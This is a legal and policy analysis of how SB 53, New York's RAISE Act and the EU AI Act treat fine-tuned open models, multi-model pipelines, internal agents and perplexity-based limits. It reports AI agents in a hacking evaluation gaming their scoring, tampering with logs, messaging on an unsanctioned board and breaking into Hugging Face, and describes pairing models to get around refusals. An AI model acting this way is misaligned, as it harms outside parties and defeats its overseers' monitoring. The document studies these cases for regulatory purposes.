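Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that it trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and a ten-person firm in Oakland fine-tunes the model with 10^20 more. Whether the Oakland firm is a frontier developer depends on two definitions in SB 53, which the online legal library Counsel Stack reproduces. A frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. The computing that counts toward the threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

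On a broad reading, the Oakland firm is a frontier developer. Fine-tuning is a form of training, and the fine-tuned model's total compute includes the original run, so the firm has trained a model that exceeds 10^26 operations. The phrase "a preceding foundation model" isn't limited to the developer's own models. A lawyer could add that the definition of a frontier developer refers to the rule for counting compute, so the firm's total can include computing that somebody else did.

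On a narrow reading, the firm itself must have used the required amount of computing, so it doesn't matter whether the fine-tuned model is a frontier model. The firm used 10^20 operations, a millionth of the threshold. The rule on later training then has the more modest purpose of stopping a developer from splitting one large project into a main run and a series of "modifications" that each look small.

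The narrow reading is better because the words about what the person has used would add almost nothing if someone else's computing counted. It also fits the law's purpose. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's targets as developers "who harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power", and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the law was designed to avoid burdening smaller companies. The findings in AGORA's copy of the act also leave smaller companies' models to possible later laws. But the drafters could have prevented the argument by writing "its own" before "preceding foundation model", and no court appears to have decided the point.

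The broad reading would make little practical difference to the Oakland firm. The firm would have only the lighter duties of a frontier developer with low revenue, and would face no civil penalties. Its release reports would cover basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, and could fit on a page.

The broad reading would matter far more to a bank or supermarket chain with over $500 million in revenue from any source. If it fine-tuned the same model for customer service, it would become a large frontier developer, with all the act's duties, and could face civil penalties. The legislature probably did not intend this, which is another reason to prefer the narrow reading. The Massachusetts Legislature's proposed *Amendment #166 to H5562* copies California's wording on fine-tuning but counts only revenue derived from AI, which would spare most such companies.

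Under the narrow reading, however, a model can exceed the threshold even though no company has used enough computing to be a frontier developer. This would happen if one company trained an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another added 2 × 10^25. The vetoed SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which Zvi describes in *Guide to SB 1047*. At 3 × 10^25 operations, it wouldn't have covered this case either, but it made clear which number applied to fine-tuners.

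Even if the Oakland firm has no duties, the original developer may have to consider what such firms will do. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* objected that the bill appeared to hold original developers responsible for modifications by unaffiliated third parties, and proposed a sentence to rule this out. The worry seems overstated for release reports, which a frontier developer owes when it deploys a new or substantially modified model itself. It is more realistic for risk assessments, because SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers foreseeable risks from deployment. Before publishing a model's weights, a large frontier developer should therefore consider what the model could do once someone removes its safeguards.

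## Systems that combine several models

Fine-tuning and distillation both produce new weights. A developer can also build a system with new abilities by connecting several existing models in a pipeline, without changing their weights. These models may come from companies that have never dealt with each other. A law that measures models one at a time may not account for what the pipeline can do.

### How developers connect models

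The simplest arrangement is a router, a program that reads each request and sends it to one of several models. It might send routine questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Only one model answers each request, but the system can still outperform the best model in it. For example, if two models each solve 60 out of 100 problems, and both solve the same 40, a system with a perfect router would solve 80.

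A planner is a model that divides a job into parts and directs specialist models to do them. Together they can complete jobs that none of the specialists could do alone, such as reading a scanned contract, checking it against a database and recording a spoken summary.

Models can also check each other's answers or vote on them. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so the two extra models increase the cost without improving accuracy.

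Finally, agents from different companies can exchange tasks. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief by Nugteren from the Canadian research institute Mila, explains that shared protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent now allow this on a large scale. The brief focuses on these exchanges because no single company can see all of them. A router or planner inside one company's product is easier to regulate because that company controls the whole system.

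### The general-purpose AI system

The AI Act's term "general-purpose AI system" fits many of these combinations. Article 3(66) defines it as an AI system that is based on a general-purpose AI model and has "the capability to serve a variety of purposes", including direct use and integration into other AI systems (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). An office agent that calls five language models qualifies, but a pipeline made entirely of narrow models doesn't, however versatile it is, because it contains no general-purpose model. The definition probably excludes few combinations for now, since the planner is usually a language model.

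Bertuzzi (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described AI agents as mainly general-purpose AI systems. This classification has limited effect, because the Act has a chapter of duties for general-purpose *models* but none for general-purpose *systems*. A company whose agent fits the definition still has to check whether the agent is high-risk and whether the transparency rules apply.

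Classifying a system as general-purpose affects who can become a provider. Under Article 25(1), a person who gives a system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, and the rule expressly includes general-purpose systems.

Under a related rule, the EU's AI Office supervises a system based on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both, according to AKOS. Exceptions include systems used by courts, police and financial institutions. The rule is easy to apply when a company puts its own model in its own chatbot. But if a company trains its own planner and rents four specialist models from other firms, it is unclear whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises the combined system.

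### Five models below the threshold

Suppose a company trains five language models, using 8 × 10^24 FLOP for each. All five are below 10^25, so the EU doesn't presume that any of them has systemic risk.

The company could merge them into one model, for instance by averaging their weights. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models require the provider to include the compute used to train all the combined weights:

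5 × (8 × 10^24) = 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The merged model is well above the threshold, and the company must notify the Commission. The company could instead write a scaffold that calls the five models in turn. No weights change, and the guidelines have no rule for adding up the compute behind separate models in a system, so each model still counts as 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Merging models by averaging their weights usually works only if the models have the same design and similar weights, typically because developers fine-tuned them from one base model. The guidelines don't specify whether the base model's training counts once or once for each version. Suppose the base took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and each of the five versions took another 10^23. The total is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP if the base counts once and 4 × 10^25 if it counts five times. Counting it once seems right, because the company did that training only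 once.

| Arrangement | Compute counted | Presumed systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained models, merged | 4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Five versions of one base model, merged | 8.4 × 10^24, if the base counts once | No |
| Five models that a scaffold calls in turn | 8 × 10^24 each | No |

It is also unclear who, if anyone, has a provider's duties when an outsider downloads five separately trained open-weight models and merges them. An outsider who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original model's training compute, and averaging weights takes almost none. The merged model could therefore have 4 × 10^25 operations behind it and no provider with duties for the merger. A regulator could instead count the other four models' training as part of the modification, which would make the modification four times as large as the original if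 all five used equal compute. This seems the more sensible reading, but someone would still have to decide which of the five was the original.

### Is there a reason for the difference?

There are decent arguments for adding up the compute of merged models but not that of connected ones. A merged model is a single object that its provider can test, document and withdraw. If its compute were not added up, a developer could also stay below the threshold by training a large model in pieces and joining them at the end.

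A pipeline has no comparable total because its user can add or remove models from one day to the next. Adding up the training compute of every model in a system would also cover harmless products, such as a router that lets customers choose among three models trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each. The total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although only one model handles each request.

But the technical difference can be very small. A developer could join the five models into one larger model, with a small trained component that selects which part handles each input. The guidelines count existing weights that a developer integrates into a new model, so the total would be at least 4 × 10^25. The developer could instead keep the models in five separate files and put the same selector in the scaffold. The two products might give identical answers, and a company wanting to avoid the heavier duties would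 choose the separate files.

The European Commission is much stricter in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems than it is on the compute threshold. The guidelines assess connected AI systems as a whole, and exclude procedural parts only if they are "genuinely separable" and don't feed outputs that materially influence the case. The Commission can justify this inconsistency legally, because the high-risk rules apply to systems and the compute threshold applies to models. That explains the Commission's reading of the Act, but it doesn't show that the Act draws the line in a good place.

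### Whether combinations are more capable

When five models are connected, nobody adds up their compute. This matters mainly if the models can do more together than the best of them can alone, and the evidence on that is mixed.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) reports one of the larger gains from combining models. On the company's internal test of research tasks, a system in which Claude Opus 4 directed several copies of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. It also reports that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra computing, which a single model could also have used.

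In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that advantage by comparing single agents with four kinds of team, using the same tools and token budgets, across 180 configurations. On financial analysis, where agents can work on different parts at once, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. The main comparison was about ways to divide work, though, so it provides less evidence about whether *different* models help each other.

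Li and colleagues (2025) examined that question more directly in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. They compared having a model combine answers from several different models with having it combine several answers from the best model alone. Using only the best model scored 6.6 percentage points higher on a test of how well models follow everyday instructions. The weaker models apparently lowered the quality of the answers by more than their variety raised it.

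These results are evidence against simply adding up the compute used to train each model in a pipeline. Five combined models trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each are not equivalent to one trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and on some tasks they may do worse than one of the five alone. But a regulator who ignored combinations would miss some very large gains.

### Harm that each model would refuse

A combination can also be dangerous without being especially capable. Nugteren cites a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, who paired Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model. The pair produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. Such a combination generally works because a person can split a harmful job so that the more capable model sees only the parts that look innocent.

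Nugteren writes that this failure "emerged solely from interaction". That is a little misleading, because *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* studied people who misuse models on purpose. Both models are also long out of date, so the 43% is weak evidence about current products. The basic problem is harder to dismiss, because each developer could truthfully report that its own model refuses the harmful request.

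The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that developers should evaluate. Nugteren objects that testing one model's tendencies can't reveal behavior that appears only when models interact, which is true if the model is tested in isolation. But under the code, developers should also match the tools of likely attackers, so they have good reason to test their model alongside a weaker open one. These provisions don't cover the five models in the example, which are below the threshold.

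### Could the Commission designate the pipeline?

The Commission's power to designate applies only to models, so it couldn't designate the scaffold with its five models as a single thing.

The European Commission might be able to designate the planner. Its AI Act Service Desk says that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for designation. A planner that directs four other models is arguably using them as tools, and the Commission could try to show that the planner matches the most advanced models when it has those tools.

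This is plausible if one company trained all five models and sells the planner to direct the others. It works badly if an unrelated firm assembled them, because the planner's developer would have to manage risks from a combination it didn't build, and the firm could switch to an undesignated planner. The Commission would also first have to learn of the pipeline, and a firm that only connects models has no duty to report how much compute was used to train them.

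### Who is responsible when the parts come from several firms

Suppose a hiring agent contains a planner from one company, a résumé reader from another and a scoring model from a third. A fourth company connects them, sells the agent under its own name and is therefore the provider of the AI system. The other three remain responsible for their own models, to the extent that the Act regulates them. If each model counts separately from the agent, as Nannini and colleagues suggest, this product could contain up to four regulated objects.

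The assembling company needs information from the others. For example, it can't document the scoring model's accuracy if the supplier won't explain how it tested the model. Article 25(4) is meant to deal with this. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an "AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

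The legislature added the words "AI model" to the article in July 2026. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) had already read "components" as including models, so the change may only confirm what the article meant. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable.

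The article applies to anything a provider has "used or integrated" in a high-risk system. This wording may make it less important to decide what counts as part of an agent. Even if a search engine is not part of the hiring agent, the agent arguably uses it as a service, and the provider would then need a written agreement with the search company. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts.

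People who publish tools or components under a free and open-source license, such as a free résumé parser, are exempt from the requirement for a written agreement. But the exemption excludes general-purpose models, so the developer of an open-weight language model apparently needs an agreement with every company that uses it in a high-risk system, and may not know that most of these companies exist. A standard document published with the weights might be enough, although that stretches the usual meaning of "agreement".

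Article 25(4) is also limited to high-risk systems, so suppliers have no duty under it to help the seller of an ordinary office agent.

### When nobody assembled the whole

Suppose the hiring agent finds another company's verification agent in an online directory and sends it an applicant's foreign degree certificate. The verification agent passes the certificate to a translation agent in a third country. The translation agent mistranslates the grade, so the applicant drops down the list. Nobody designed this chain, and the same agents may never be combined in this way again.

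The hiring agent still has a provider, who has to make it resilient to errors from other systems. But the provider has no written agreement with the verification company and has never heard of the translation company. Article 25(4) might not cover the translation company, which supplied its service to another supplier. The safest course is to let the agent use only services on an approved list, though this makes it less flexible. The provider could instead let the agent accept other companies' terms automatically, but such terms are unlikely to include access for testing.

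The Commission's draft rule on combined systems could make the whole chain high-risk, but it wouldn't make anyone the chain's provider. Nugteren points out that the rule also doesn't cover risks from separately controlled agents that serve no shared high-risk purpose. For example, thousands of shopping agents could react to one another and drive up the price of a medicine. Each agent might be a low-risk product, and no provider would have to assess their combined effect.

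The brief uses the "Flash Crash" of 2010 as a precedent. Automated trading programs reacted to each other and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value, although none had malfunctioned. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because those programs traded on regulated exchanges that kept detailed records, while agents that connect through a directory may leave records scattered among several companies, or no records at all.

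Even with good records, it might be unclear who was at fault. Nugteren cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who tested how well AI could find the cause of failures in teams of agents. The AI identified the responsible agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the exact step in at most 14.2%. Human experts needed over 30 hours to label the failures and marked 15% to 30% of cases as uncertain. In the hiring example, each company would have only its own part of the record.

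The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to analyze how their systems interact with others, but each provider does so from the perspective of its own system. Providers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report them to national authorities. An official investigating the mistranslated grade might therefore have to piece together what happened from several partial reports.

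The transparency rules make some of the chain visible. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, an agent that may interact with people must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting, even when it works with other agents. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* explains that the duty doesn't cover an agent that interacts only with machines, so the translation agent would not have to identify itself to anyone.

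### The US state laws

The definitions in California's and New York's frontier laws do not mention merged weights or systems of several models. The five models in the EU example would be outside both laws even if their training operations were added together, because the total is below the 10^26 threshold. Adding them together would matter if a developer merged five models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations each, since each model is below the threshold but the total, 1.5 × 10^26, is above it.

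California counts the computing used for later modifications toward a model's total, and merging is plausibly one of those modifications. But the averaging itself uses almost no computing, and the law doesn't specify whether all five original training runs count. Counting them would fit the law's purpose, since the developer did use that much computing to make the model.

If the developer instead connects the five models with a scaffold, a lawyer could argue that the pipeline is a single model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, because California's definition of an AI model, read literally, could cover a whole assembled agent. That argument is probably wrong, because the law refers to one original training run and the pipeline had five.

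Colorado's law on automated decisions handles combined models more easily because it doesn't depend on how many models produced the output. The employer owes applicants the same notices and explanations whichever company's agent made the mistake, though it might struggle to explain the role of a translation agent it didn't know about.

California's AB 316 stops all of these companies from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it still lets the hiring company blame the verification company, and the verification company blame the translator. An applicant who sued could face a long argument about which of the three agents caused the error.

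## Agents used inside the company that built them

A company can also build an agent and use it only internally. AI developers often do this for a while, because their own staff can use a new model before it is ready for customers. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. In early 2026, METR found that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

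An internal agent can write code, run experiments or help train its successor, often with wide access to the company's computers. Many duties in AI law don't apply to it, because they begin only when a company sells, releases or supplies its product.

### When the EU's rules begin

The AI Act applies to providers who place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or who put an AI system into service there. Placing something on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's "own use in the Union for its intended purpose".

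The words "own use" bring some internal agents under the Act. A company in Madrid that builds an agent to rank its own job applicants puts the agent into service, so it is both provider and deployer of a high-risk system. It will have both sets of duties once the high-risk rules start to apply. The Act has no equivalent rule for models, whose providers have duties only once they place a model on the market.

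Several provisions then exclude research or internal use:

| Provision | What it excludes | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for scientific research | Research must be the sole purpose |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a system or model is on the market or in service | Testing in real-world conditions is not excluded |
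| Article 3(63) | Models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market | Ends when the model reaches the market |
| Recital 97 | A company's own models, used for purely internal processes | Doesn't apply if the process is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights |

The Act doesn't define scientific research. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also treats scientific research more leniently than research aimed at a product. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be scientific research, while finding ways to use data-center chips more efficiently would be product research.

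The analogy works for clear cases, but Pistillo concedes that some pure science is enormous, such as the particle collider at CERN, and that it is unclear how far research with general results will contribute to training future models. An agent that helps train a company's next commercial model would be hard to call purely scientific under any test.

Article 2(8) concerns work on the agent itself before anyone puts it into service. It is hard to apply to AI companies because they use models while still training them. Anthropic, for example, gave its staff successive versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during the late stages of training. A sensible reading is that a version is in service once staff rely on it for real work, even if training continues. Recital 25 supports this reading because it preserves the duties that arise when a company puts the result of its research into service.

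Recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", so their providers can't rely on the allowance for internal processes. For other models, much depends on what counts as essential, because the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat a model used for essential internal processes as placed on the market. A company that uses an unreleased model only to summarize staff meetings probably has no duties. But if the model screens dangerous requests to the company's public chatbot, the company has arguably placed it on the market, even though no customer uses it directly.

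### A model that never leaves the company

It remains unclear whether a company has duties for a very large model that it trains, uses for years and never releases. On the most natural reading of Article 2(1), it has none, because it never placed the model on the market. The sentence in recital 97 about systemic risk suggests otherwise, but a recital can't override an article.

Pistillo considers two ways to bring such a model under the Act. One is for a court to decide that a company places a model on the market by using it in its own business. Pistillo has doubts about this reading because it would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

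The more persuasive argument relies on another part of recital 97. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. An internal agent is such a system, so a company that gives its staff an agent built on its own model would have placed that model on the market.

This reading avoids the odd result that the Act would cover a weak internal system built on a narrow model but not the company's most capable agent. The main difficulty is that the company's own use has to be in the EU. A Californian company whose Californian staff use an agent on American servers might not meet that condition. Pistillo suggests that giving access to staff in a European office could be enough, and that sending them the agent's research results might be too, but no court has settled the point.

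The rules differ for a model that the company later releases. Providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce those risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If two companies used equally dangerous models internally and only one eventually released its model, only that company would clearly have had duties from the start.

### What California and New York require before release

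In California, starting to train a large enough model already makes a company a frontier developer, and several of its duties don't depend on releasing anything. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large frontier developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they:

- review risks and safeguards before using a frontier model extensively inside the company
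- protect the weights of unreleased models
- assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The release report is due only when a developer makes a model available to a third party. Giving outside testers access to a model doesn't count if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

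The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same rules, with some differences that matter for internal agents:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Is training enough? | Yes | Yes, and a large developer must file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model in the state |
| Summaries of internal-use assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state agrees to |
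| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Location | No express limit to California | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Both laws leave the content of the internal-use assessment largely to the company. They mainly make the company write down what it will do, follow that plan and tell the state about the results. This is fairly light regulation, but much clearer than the EU's position on unreleased models.

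Both states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

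The part about deception is the most useful for catching problems early because it requires no injury or damage. Companies don't have to report deception under it if the deception happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

SB 53 also leaves a small gap during training, because a model doesn't literally meet its definition of a frontier model until training has passed 10^26 operations. If an agent running on a half-trained version attacked someone before then, the company could argue that it had no frontier model to report on. The law encourages reports about smaller models but doesn't require them.

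### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could hack. The agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole evaluation. They then spent days working together to make the scoring software accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board,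 and 700 took part in the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that the agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models and that the attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

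The laws discussed so far apply to these agents roughly as follows:

| Law | Did it cover the agents in July 2026? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systems | Probably not, because OpenAI was still testing them | No duties |
| EU AI Act, rules on models | Only if the experimental versions belonged to a model on the EU market, or one that later reached it | Duties to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents |
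| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the models' training had passed 10^26 operations | Duty to follow a framework covering internal use, and perhaps to report the incident |
| New York's and Illinois's frontier laws | No, because they start in 2027 | No duties yet |
| Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions | No, because the agents made no decisions about individuals | No duties |
| California's AB 316 | Yes | OpenAI couldn't defend a damages claim by arguing that the agents acted autonomously |

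Under the EU's rules, each agent was an AI system, since it combined a model with a scaffold. But the Act excludes testing done before a system is put into service. The hacking evaluation was a test, and OpenAI hadn't put the agents into service for their intended purpose. A regulator could reply that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that Hugging Face's computers met that description. That argument would probably fail, because the Act uses "real-world conditions" for planned trials outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had meant to keep the test closed. Even if it succeeded, the agents had no high-risk purpose, so the result would be much the same as for the retailer's server agent.

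How the rules on models apply is less certain. When a company trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, so an experimental version of a model already on sale could fall under the duties for systemic risk. OpenAI could argue that a version used only for research isn't a general-purpose model under Article 3(63). In any case, the Commission couldn't enforce these duties at the time, because its powers only began on August 2.

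California's SB 53 fits best because it was in force and specifically mentions models that get around oversight during internal use. Whether OpenAI also had to report the break-in depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. There are no reports of deaths or injuries, or of the billion dollars in damage that would make the attack a catastrophe under the law, so the only part of the definition that could still apply is the one covering deception.

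Tampering with logs looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. The exception for evaluations shouldn't apply, because ExploitGym tested hacking rather than honesty. Hundreds of agents jointly attacking another company probably also demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, since evading a developer's control is one of the dangers the law lists. But OpenAI could argue that fooling a scoring program is ordinary cheating and doesn't demonstrate such a risk. So the law doesn't clearly require reporting the attack, even though it addresses this kind of risk.

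New York's definition would raise the same question next year, as well as the question of whether the model was "operating" in the state. An attack on Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York, doesn't necessarily mean that the model was operating there.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint cites two statutes, neither of them written for AI:

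- **Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code**, the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.
- **Section 3494 of the Civil Code**, which lets public authorities take action to end a public nuisance.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections when it trains and experiments with models, and that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab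 has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards.

Neither statute in the caption depends on a definition of AI, a compute threshold or a release date, which makes them useful to a plaintiff suing over an incident that happened during testing. SB 53 could still be relevant, because a plaintiff can use a violation of another law to show that a business practice is "unlawful" under section 17200. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its published framework. Breaking those policies would violate that requirement only if they were part of the framework.

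Four days earlier, several advocacy groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under section 17200 alone. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mentions other incidents, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. General law can clearly apply to these events, but the courts have not yet decided what it required the companies to do beforehand.

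### Should research be exempt?

The best reason for exempting research is that developers learn what a model can do by testing it, so they couldn't meet a law that demanded proof of safety before the first test. Such a law would also burden universities and small laboratories, whose experiments rarely affect outsiders, and it might discourage the study of dangerous behavior. Product law has traditionally made a similar exemption, since a prototype that stays in a workshop can't injure a customer.

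That reasoning assumes that a prototype can't affect anyone outside the company during testing. Software agents can reach other people's computers during a test, and a company may be testing its most capable models with the fewest safeguards. Hugging Face wasn't a customer for the models that attacked it, and a report due at release or an assessment due before sale would have come too late to help.

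Defenders of the exemption could say that companies already have strong legal reasons to contain their tests, because hacking is illegal and a company that causes damage can be sued for compensation. This argument is partly convincing, especially for companies with a lot to lose. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and outsiders may not know that a test is happening.

The case for exempting research is strongest when the research is contained. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, includes controlled conditions in its definition of scientific research. The AI Act's exclusions for research and testing have no such requirement, so a developer can rely on them without showing that its agents can't escape containment.

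## Proposals for drawing the boundary differently

A containment condition for research would be a small repair to the AI Act. Larger changes would make duties depend on something other than training compute, a stated purpose or a release date. Six such changes would treat the three hard cases very differently:

| What the duties would depend on | Agent on a rented model | Fine-tuned open model | Pipeline |
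|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | Only if someone tests the whole agent | Only if someone tests it after fine-tuning | Only if someone tests the models together |
| The size of the company | Not if the builder is small | Not if the fine-tuner is small | Yes, if a large developer builds it |
| Coordination of agents | Only if it directs other agents | No | Yes |
| Actions and permissions | Yes | Once it is part of an agent | Yes, agent by agent |
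| A definition of "AI agent" | Yes | Once it is part of an agent | Usually |
| A defined risk, with "AI" left undefined | If it creates that risk | If it creates that risk | If it creates that risk |

### Measured capability instead of compute

LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that industry and government mostly agree that the law should have a separate category for the most advanced AI systems. Compute is the usual way to identify them. Caputo (2025) warned that rules based on pre-training compute would become less effective because developers seemed to be reaching the limits of pre-training.

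OpenAI's own figures partly support this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of the progress in between came from the training that follows pre-training. But pre-training has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so it hadn't reached its limit.

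The figures come from Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss,

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it had to pick between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

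Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The proposal is for an industry agreement, but a legislature could use the same measurements to set a legal threshold.

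Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the model's perplexity stays the same.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own scores and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details:

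- **It leaves out reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
- **Developers can game it.** A change in training can make the loss worse without making the model any weaker, at almost no cost.
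- **It could push developers toward reinforcement learning,** which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives an extreme example of gaming. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, no matter how capable it is.

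Ivanov also estimated how much progress perplexity misses, by fitting a straight-line formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models that predicts each one's capability score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. If the same pattern held for all developers, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold for closed models, or once a cap gave developers a reason to put all their effort into later training. The result means that models just under a legal perplexity threshold would become more capable every year, which is also the main problem with compute thresholds.

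Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.69 and 0.50, so the second looks much closer to any limit. This problem seems fixable, since Ivanov adjusted the scores so that they didn't depend on how a model splits text.

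Even if perplexity could be measured perfectly, it would help very little with the three hard cases, because the score describes a model straight after pre-training. It stays the same when a four-person company adds a browser and a payment account, or when a start-up removes the model's refusals. A pipeline of five models has five scores rather than one for the whole pipeline.

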